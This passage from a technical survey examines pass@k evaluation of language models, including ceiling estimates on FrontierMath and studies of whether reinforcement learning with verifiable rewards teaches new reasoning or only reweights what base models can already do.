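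The result depends on how one extrapolates the pattern. If GPT-5's gain from each doubling of runs is instead about 70% of the previous gain, which also matches the table fairly well, further runs add 3.5 points in total and the ceiling is just under 50%. If every further doubling adds 1.5 points, there is no ceiling below 100%, but reaching 70% takes about two million runs. Epoch AI acknowledges it cannot rule out slow growth without a limit.

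As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them. This rules out a large number of unsolved problems that need only a few more tries, but not a moderate number. If a quarter of the 125, about 11% of the benchmark, had been solvable in 100 more samples, ten random picks would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The check also left out the problems that other models had solved and GPT-5 had not, where GPT-5 was presumably more likely to succeed.

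A few hundred samples also cannot distinguish an impossible problem from one the model rarely solves. Epoch AI imagines a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it once in 1,024 samples on average, and would need 709 samples for an even chance of solving it at least once. With 132 samples, that chance is only 12%, but Epoch AI would still count the problem as within the model's reach.

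### The 94% score a year later

The best score on FrontierMath was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

The estimate concerned the models available in October 2025, so the 94% does not refute it. Later models had different success probabilities, which the 2025 runs could not have measured. Anyone who read the 70% as a limit on what AI would soon be able to do would have been wrong within a year. Epoch AI reasoned that if a model has solved a problem once, later models will probably solve it reliably, so it used the 57% to look ahead and found a projected score of 70% in the first half of 2026 believable. It also proposed to check how much of any future gain came from problems that no model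 had yet solved. It would count that part of the gain as new capability and not just better reliability.

That comparison is no longer straightforward, because the benchmark was corrected before the 94% result. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The version released in June corrected 123 problems at the levels the estimate covers and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

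The errors also weaken the 2025 estimate as a statement about the models of the time, because a model marked wrong on a hundred attempts at a problem may have solved it every time. If the verifier would reject every correct answer to a third of the problems, a perfect mathematician would score about 67%, and a ceiling of 70% would reflect the benchmark more than the models. Subtracting a third for errors, instead of 10%, leaves no sound problems beyond the models' reach. This calculation is rough, since the review included a harder fourth level and models sometimes match a faulty key, as the smaller Llama did on GSM8K.

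### One expensive attempt per problem

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ask current models to prove or disprove in Lean 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. They complain that announcements of AI proofs often omit the number of attempts and the cost, so they fix the budget in advance and report every result. Epoch AI (2026) specifies one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 between them.

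A model can reason at length and run code within one such attempt, so k = 1 here involves far more work and costs far more than one sample in the earlier experiments. At the price Brown and colleagues paid, all 75,000 DeepSeek sessions on SWE-bench Lite would cost about $540. A single attempt at each of the 68 conjectures can cost up to $20,400 per model, and 10,000 attempts at each could cost $204 million.

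With so few attempts, a model that fails all 68 could still have an average success probability of up to 4.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, it would solve about three problems in a typical run, one more than GPT-6 Astra did.

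## Comparisons of base models and reinforcement-trained models at large k

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a language model new ways to reason or only makes it do more often what it could already do occasionally. They test this by comparing a base model with its trained version at large k. If training adds nothing new, the base model should, given enough samples, solve everything the trained model solves.

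GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm in these comparisons, draws a group of samples for each training problem and gives correct samples a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight samples are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct samples more probable and those of the wrong samples less probable. If all eight samples are wrong, each gets 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 0.02, this happens 85% of the time. Training on other problems still changes the same parameters, so p can fall on a problem the model rarely solves, even if the model never trains on that problem.

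### How the curves cross

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each of them with probability 0.02 per sample. Training raises the probability on one problem to 0.5 and lowers it on the other to 0. The trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%, while the base model's keeps rising:

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 50.0% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
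| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 50.0% |

The two models' pass@k curves cross at k = 35. A developer who evaluates both models with one sample per problem will conclude that training made the model far better, while one who draws a hundred will conclude that training made it worse.

### The April 2025 comparison

Yue and colleagues looked for crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models were mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The programming models included one with 14 billion parameters, and the visual model solved mathematics problems with diagrams. In programming and visual reasoning, the "base" model had already been through some fine-tuning, so the comparison shows only the effect of the RLVR stage.

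Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same settings: a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and, on mathematics problems, a limit of 16,384 tokens. The budget was 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of contest problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models typically overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

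Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. They took two AIME problems and drew 16 responses from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on the more predictable of its own, so they concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

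Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when one step is very improbable. If the base model gives one essential token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, but the model would almost never write the solution.

To find out whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues used six algorithms to train the 7B model on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

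| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
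| GRPO, three times as many steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The six algorithms gave similar results. On Omni-MATH, every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, a gap Yue and colleagues use to measure how much room for improvement the algorithms leave. But the table only weakly supports their summary that base models consistently overtake trained ones. At k = 256, three of the six trained models at least matched the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six were slightly ahead of it on MATH500. The clear loss came with longer training, which lowered GRPO's Omni-MATH score by another 4.4 points at k = 256 while raising it by 3.2 at k = 1.

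Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, and Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

### From pass@k to a reasoning boundary

Yue and colleagues infer that the abilities of RLVR-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". This inference relies on several assumptions in addition to the pass@k curves.

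Under one definition, a problem lies within a model's boundary if the model solves it at least once in a few hundred samples, and outside it otherwise. This definition requires correct answers to come from sound reasoning rather than guesses, which researchers have checked by reading the answers. It also requires the prompt, temperature and length limit to suit the base model and the reinforcement-trained model equally well.

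Even if all of this is true, a list of the problems a model solved doesn't identify the reasoning methods it used. A model might learn an elegant method for a problem that the base model could already solve by trying every case, and the list would stay the same. Finally, the conclusion has to hold for RLVR in general, not just for the models tested. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that better exploration, longer training or interaction with an environment might produce something new.

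### Comparisons in which the trained model stays ahead

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 92,000 problems from six domains, including mathematics, code, logic and table reading, and called the resulting models Guru. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of the 7B model and its base crossed at k = 64, while the 32B curves did not cross in the range they sampled.

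On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to fill in a grid, both Guru models stayed ahead of their base models at every budget tested. The 7B model stopped improving at about k = 32, while the 32B model was still improving at the largest k tested. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR mostly draws out existing skills in mathematics, which is common in pretraining data, but can teach new skills in domains that are rare in that data. Training on the puzzles themselves seems to have been necessary. Two 7B models that other teams had trained from the same base on mathematics scored at most 1% on the puzzles with a few samples each, compared with 39% for Guru-7B, on a scale that gives partial credit.

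Model size may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on questions about gene editing and found a crossing at 1.5 billion parameters but none at 7 billion. However, their questions were multiple choice with five options. Random guessing has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so success at large k is weak evidence of reasoning on these questions. Yue and colleagues also found a crossing on Minerva with a larger model, at 32 billion parameters.

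The results also depend on the stage of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The choice of training problems may also matter. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a curriculum of problems at the edge of the model's ability improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

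### Prolonged training

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that RLVR can extend a model's abilities. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that prolonged training yielded strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling, particularly in domains where the base model was weak.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a successor, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps, along with 19 other released models. All of them started from models that already reasoned at length before answering, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang drew eight samples per problem and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

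- Finishing is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong all eight times.

The subtraction is there because eight samples can easily miss a problem that a model sometimes solves. If two identical models each missed a few problems by chance, the two scores would roughly cancel.

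Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved with a budget of eight samples, which is small enough that a success can easily look new. The base model produced a correct answer to 87 of them when it got 56 more samples. Its answers were wrong in substance in every available sample on only five problems, two of which came from ProRL v2.

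However, the result for ProRL v2 depends on how one treats unfinished answers. Its training had a limit of 8,000 tokens, and its base model often ran out of tokens before answering. Yang counts a problem toward reach only if all eight of the base model's samples finished. If Yang also counted problems the base model never solved for which some samples were cut off, ProRL v2's reach on physics would be much higher, at 6.7 points. Some of that would come from the token limit, since the base models in this group solved 44% of such problems when they had 64,000 tokens. Yang's tests therefore do not rule out a modest gain from prolonged training, and they do not repeat the large-k comparison behind the original claim.

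The same data give little evidence that training makes models unable to solve many problems they could solve before. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 83% of the physics problems that their base models solved at least once in eight tries, and the base models solved 85% of the problems that the trained models solved.

### Agents that use tools

An agent with a search tool can use what it finds in one search to choose the next, so its result depends on the number of searches as well as the number of attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5 agent on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. One set of 100 test questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

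On this set the curves crossed in the opposite direction. The base agent was slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% to 33.5%), but the trained agent overtook it near k = 4. At k = 64 the trained agent solved 81% of the questions and the base agent 77%. A third agent, which learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, solved 73%.

Zhai and colleagues have too few results to support their conclusion that training gave the agent abilities that the base agent lacked at any sampling budget. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent missed, and the base agent solved one that the trained agent missed. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On a second set of 100 questions, which needed two separate searches, the split was again five to one, and the combined split of ten to two would occur by chance about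 4% of the time. That is some evidence of an improvement at k = 64. But 64 straight failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6% per attempt, so the base agent may well have been able to answer all ten questions with more attempts. The paper's analysis of the agents' searches also found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies that the base agent already used.

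Published comparisons for coding agents use much smaller sampling budgets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that, with one set of tools, a stage of reinforcement learning on code repair raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 41.9% to 44.3% and pass@4 from 55.2% to 57.4%. Four attempts are too few to tell whether the curves would cross at larger k.

### Whether an equal k is a fair comparison

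A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same number of samples, for example because base models are sensitive to how a response begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made the base model Olmo-3-7B start each response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". This raised its pass@1 on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RLVR-trained version. Training had itself raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. A trained model's large lead at k = 1 may therefore be due only to the base model's poor choice of opening.

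On harder problems, the opening of a response explains only part of the difference between the base and trained models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) forced the 4B Qwen3 base model to begin its responses to 120 AIME problems with "Alright". Its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

Temperature can also change the pass@k curves. RLVR makes outputs less varied, so a temperature that suits the base model may be too low for the trained one. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, and the base model still had the higher pass@k at large k. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher temperature or top-p recovered part of the loss. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a base model did not match its trained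 version on AIME 2025 when sampled at a single temperature, but did when sampled at several. Each model then failed three of the 30 problems, including two that both failed. This comparison is also not quite even, because only the base model was sampled at several temperatures.

A tight token limit favors whichever model writes shorter answers. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and were more accurate than the base models at a limit of 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% at that limit and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) likewise reports that training under a fixed token limit brought large gains at small limits and smaller gains above the training limit. Yang recommends comparing the models at or above the limit used in training. A lower limit can also make a trained model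 look worse than it is if training taught it to write long answers.

Samples also differ in cost. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples per problem from each Qwen3 model, and at equal k the 4B curves met at about k = 256:

| k | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
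| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The trained 4B model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens, twice the base model's 3,248. A user could therefore draw about 128 base samples with the tokens needed for 64 trained samples. The 128 base samples solve 52.5% of the problems, and the 64 trained samples solve 51.9%. When both models use the same number of tokens, the base model thus catches up by the time the trained model has drawn 64 samples, whereas at equal k the curves meet at k = 256. But equal k is the better comparison for someone who checks every answer by hand and spends far more on checking than on tokens.

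### What a crossing shows about ability

A crossing shows that the trained model succeeds less often than the base model on some problems, but not that it can no longer solve them. In the example with two problems, if training lowered p on the second problem to 0.001 instead of 0, the base model would take the lead at k = 37 instead of 35, a difference too small to measure on any real benchmark. Yet the trained model would have a 63% chance of solving the second problem in a thousand samples.

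Whether training added or removed an ability again depends on how high the success probability must be for a problem to count as solvable. If any probability above 0.01 is enough, the base model in that example could solve both problems, and training left it able to solve only one. Under the stricter thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the base model's 0.02 on each problem was too low, so it could solve neither, and training made it able to solve one.

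A crossing also does not rule out that training taught the model something new. On a benchmark of 100 problems, a trained model that gains five problems and loses ten scores five points below the base model, and the average curve does not show the gains. To find them, researchers have to follow individual problems through training. Doing so may also explain why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) and similar studies find losses at large k.

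A model's own pass@k curve also doesn't capture everything useful that it learned. Zhang and colleagues generated solutions with the 4B base model but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid nearly matched the trained model at k = 1 and solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model probably isn't due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The trained model's choices were evidently more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, although the hybrid has to run both models at every step.

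Results in which the curves do not cross are just as hard to interpret. If training raises p on a problem from 0.0001 to 0.3, the trained model will usually solve it within a few tries, while the base model has only a 10% chance in 1,024 samples. On a benchmark of such problems, the trained model would lead at every budget that Yue and colleagues used. With 10,000 samples, however, the base model would have a 63% chance of solving any one of them. A wide lead at k = 1,024 therefore shows that training lets an ordinary user get solutions within a few tries that almost nobody would have found by sampling the base model. It does not show that the base model was unable to solve the problems.

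## Training experiments that follow individual problems

The change in average pass@k shows only gains minus losses, so it cannot show whether a model has learned to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others. Several teams have therefore compared results on each problem before and after training.

### Problems gained and lost

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports such a comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight samples per problem in each pass. They tested the base model and six checkpoints saved during training on 976 other problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, drawing 256 samples per problem from each model.

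The base model solved 711 problems at least once and failed the other 265 on every sample. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved, a net loss of 114 problems, or 11.7% of the set. The paper concludes that RLVR teaches the model to solve problems that the base model could not, but that this gain is not visible in the average.

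Zero successes in 256 samples are only weak evidence that the base model could not solve a problem, since its success probability could still be as high as 1.2%. With another 256 samples, it would probably have solved some of the 265 problems without any training. The share of problems that a model fails in one batch of 256 and solves in the next is pass@512 minus pass@256. The paper does not give pass@512, but going from 128 to 256 samples raised the base model's pass@k by 3.4 points on OlympiadBench, 4.3 on Minerva and 10.1 on AIME 2025. If the next doubling added as much, the model would solve about 38 of the 265 problems in a second batch. By symmetry, it would also fail about 38 problems that it had solved in the first.

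The 70 gains after two epochs are nearly twice what resampling alone would produce. After 20 epochs, the 38 gains are no more than resampling would produce, while the 152 losses are four times what it would produce. Early training therefore seems to have raised p on some very hard problems, and later training seems to have undone much of that increase. The resampling baseline is rough, because the published curves show the base model solving about 55 more problems than the tracking does, apparently under a more lenient scoring rule.

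The paper includes a test of whether the gains could be noise. If p has not changed and a problem has c successes in the two batches combined, the probability that all of them fall in the later batch is C(256, c)/C(512, c), which is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 70 early gains, 43 had a single success and only three had five or more. The researchers also think that short training partly teaches a model to present answers in the form the verifier expects, so some of the early improvement may not be mathematical.

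*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a case in which RLVR produced no gains. The base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples. After RLVR, the model still solved none of the other ten and no longer solved one of the 20, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. Ten problems are too few to contradict the larger experiment. If each had the 14% chance of a gain seen there after 20 epochs, all ten would stay unsolved about a fifth of the time.

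### Training on the problems that the model fails

Slightly raising a problem's single-try success rate p raises its pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, the multiplier is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. Training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight tries can therefore hardly improve that problem's pass@256, but it still changes parameters that the model uses on every other problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* calls such updates overtraining. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

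The researchers then trained a model only on problems with no success in the latest eight samples. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes led to progressively larger declines. GRPO would get no training signal from eight wrong samples, but this version gives each one a reward of −1, which makes all eight less probable. The updates include no correct solutions, so the probability removed from the wrong answers shifts to the model's other possible outputs. Any correct solution that becomes more common this way was presumably already among the model's less probable outputs.

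Some problems that a model fails eight times in a row are still solvable with more samples. A model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem will fail all of eight attempts 87% of the time.

A refined method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much an update is likely to improve pass@16, given the number of successes in eight samples. Problems with four or more successes get no weight. The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that uses all the problems.

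| Benchmark | Base, k = 1 | BBG, k = 1 | Base, k = 256 | REINFORCE, k = 256 | BBG, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

At k = 256, BBG's lead over the base model is three problems on AIME 2025, two on MATH500, at most one on Minerva and none on OlympiadBench. The comparison uses one training run per method. These results are much stronger evidence that BBG keeps the model from losing problems it could already solve than that it lets the model solve new ones.

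### Which problems training loses

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH three times, with different random seeds, and sorted 3,000 held-out problems by the base model's p. The losses fell mainly on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves rarely (p between about 0.2% and 10%). On average, the trained model lost 654 of these problems, and its pass@256 on the group fell by 39 points.

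Zhou's explanation is that GRPO seldom learns from the rarest of these successes, because most groups of eight samples contain no correct solution, while updates on easier problems make the model's outputs less varied. A rare correct solution can therefore become too unlikely to appear before training ever rewards it. The experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this explanation, since the base model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems at most four times in 256 attempts.

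The remedy is to draw eight samples from the base model for each training problem. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If all eight are wrong, GRPO skips the problem, and a penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to the base model's. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 was 10.2% for the base model, 25.1% for GRPO, and 29.0% for GRPO with the remedy. Pass@256 was 69.1%, 68.3%, and 73.0%, respectively. On MATH500, GRPO did not fall below the base model at k = 256 even without the remedy.

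Zhou therefore excludes from ordinary training much the same kind of problem that the overtraining experiment selects for it. Both remedies can work because each limits how much easy problems change the model's behavior on hard ones. The overtraining experiment drops the easy problems, while Zhou's penalty directly limits changes in the model's behavior on the hard ones. Zhou does not claim that the penalty creates new abilities, and the trained models gained almost nothing on problems outside the base model's reach.

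The size of the effect is uncertain. One of Zhou's tables shows 201 lost problems across all groups, fewer than the 654 in the boundary group alone, and Zhou does not explain the difference. The evidence also comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, and Zhou tried each alternative remedy only once.

A model that stops solving a problem during training may still be able to finish a solution once it has started one. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tracked 150 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, through the training of a 3B Qwen2.5 model. Pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% by step 50 and then fell to 38.5% by step 275, while pass@1 rose from 0.1% to 28.5%. Much of the early rise may have come from learning the output format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were formatted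 correctly.

Zhou and Li then gave the final model the first number and operation of solutions that it rarely attempted. It completed these 21% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the help. An early checkpoint completed 11% with the same help, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it almost never started. A user who samples the model without hints will rarely see those solutions, but a search program that tries every opening can still find them.

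### A theorem about fixed strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Liu's model has a fixed set of strategies for all problems. If it picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj, then the success probability on x is

p_x = sum over j of w_j × q_xj.

Training changes only the weights w_j. It multiplies each one by e^(τ × f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The main results need two assumptions:

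- Exclusive specialization: for each strategy, there are some problems that only it can solve.
- Fine coverage: only strategies with an average success rate below the base model's pass@1 can solve the base model's hardest problems.

Under exclusive specialization, every gain in pass@1 lowers p on some problem, because one strategy can gain weight only if another loses it. If fine coverage also holds, the hardest problems are among those where p falls, so the base model must overtake the trained one at some large k.

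For example, suppose that strategy A solves nine of ten problems half of the time, and strategy B solves only the tenth, also half of the time. The base model picks A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and training raises A's share to 98%. Pass@1 rises from 37% to 44%, but the chance of solving the tenth problem in one sample falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 6 onward.

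Liu's bound on the number of crossings requires neither assumption. Let G(p) be the share of problems on which the trained model's success probability is at most p, minus the same share for the base model. Then

trained pass@k − base pass@k = −k × ∫ (1 − p)^(k−1) × G(p) dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As k grows, the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) shifts the weight toward hard problems, and Liu shows that the difference can change sign at most as often as G does. If training makes all problems below some p harder and all those above it easier, as in the example, the curves cross at most once. Liu states this for any training that keeps problems in the same order of difficulty, but that is not sufficient. Such training can lower, raise and again lower p along the scale, and G then changes sign more than once.

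The theorem does not necessarily conflict with BBG, which raised pass@1 on every benchmark and, on MATH500, raised pass@k at every k tested. The pass@k curves could cross beyond k = 256, BBG does not perform the update that Liu analyzes, and real models may violate the theorem's assumptions. Most importantly, Liu holds every q_xj fixed, so training can neither improve a strategy nor create one. In Countdown, by contrast, the model became better at completing solutions from a given opening.

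Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore largely follows from assuming that the base model gives every strategy some weight, and so starts with p above zero on every problem that the trained model can solve. The theorem explains how reweighting alone can produce a crossing, but it cannot show that actual training only reweights. Liu trained no models and instead applied the analysis to Zhou's published Omni-MATH averages, in which GRPO's lead over the base model shrinks from 14.9 points at k = 1 to 3.0 at k = 64 and becomes a deficit of 0.8 at k = 256. This single crossing is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it.

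### What changes inside the model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They examined 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K problems. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input, to tell the altered solutions from the originals.

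Bangera and Gupta scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random altered solution above a random original, so guessing scores 0.5. For errors that added 3 to a number, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, and scores for two other kinds of error were similarly flat. Another probe, for telling early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of reasoning errors.

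This evidence covers a short stretch of training. The earliest checkpoint already had 200 steps of RLVR, so the comparison includes no model from before RLVR, and pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta also treat a rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% as proof that the model had the knowledge all along. That rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, and a model learning new methods could produce the same rise. A model could also learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at representing arithmetic slips.

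### Rewarding pass@k directly

Ordinary RLVR rewards each sample separately, which amounts to maximizing pass@1. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes an alternative that gives a group of k samples a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) develops reward formulas for this objective and reports that optimizing it keeps a model's outputs varied and leads to more solved problems.

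Pass@k training weights a problem with single-sample success rate p by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, a problem with p = 0.01 gets about 120 times as much weight as one with p = 0.5, whereas pass@1 training weights them equally. According to *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026), optimizing pass@k can lower pass@1, because an update that helps the heavily weighted hard problems may hurt the others.

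Pass@k training still depends on successes that the model already produces, since a group without a correct sample earns no reward under this objective either. The method can turn a rare success into a common one, but when the success rate p is close to zero, the improvement has to come from training on other problems or from outside help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher-guided curriculum on 128 problems that the base model could not solve, and pass@k on AIME then rose at every k up to 256. Because the teacher supplied part of what the model learned, this result does not show that the ability was already in the base model.

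### Getting more from a base model without training

If RLVR only makes a base model's more probable solutions more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which draws whole responses with probability proportional to their original probability raised to a power. Karan and Du used the fourth power, so a response originally twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

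Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. It starts with B 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. If power sampling squares the probabilities of complete responses, A gets a weight of 0.16 and B gets a total of 0.12, so the model starts with A 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token instead, which gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the model starts with A only 31% of the time. Power sampling therefore favors openings that lead to one highly probable response.

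Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the procedure:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors text with a higher probability under the base model.
4. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

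No verifier or training data is involved. The table gives the accuracy of a single final response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the GRPO version was trained only on MATH.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
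| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling, which uses only the base model's own probabilities, recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH500. This is strong evidence that the model could already solve those problems before GRPO training. Low temperature alone accounts for two-thirds of the gain, so the plain base score understates what the model could do on one try. At larger k, power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO on MATH500 and eventually met the base model's curve. It takes about nine times as many tokens per response as ordinary sampling, although Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

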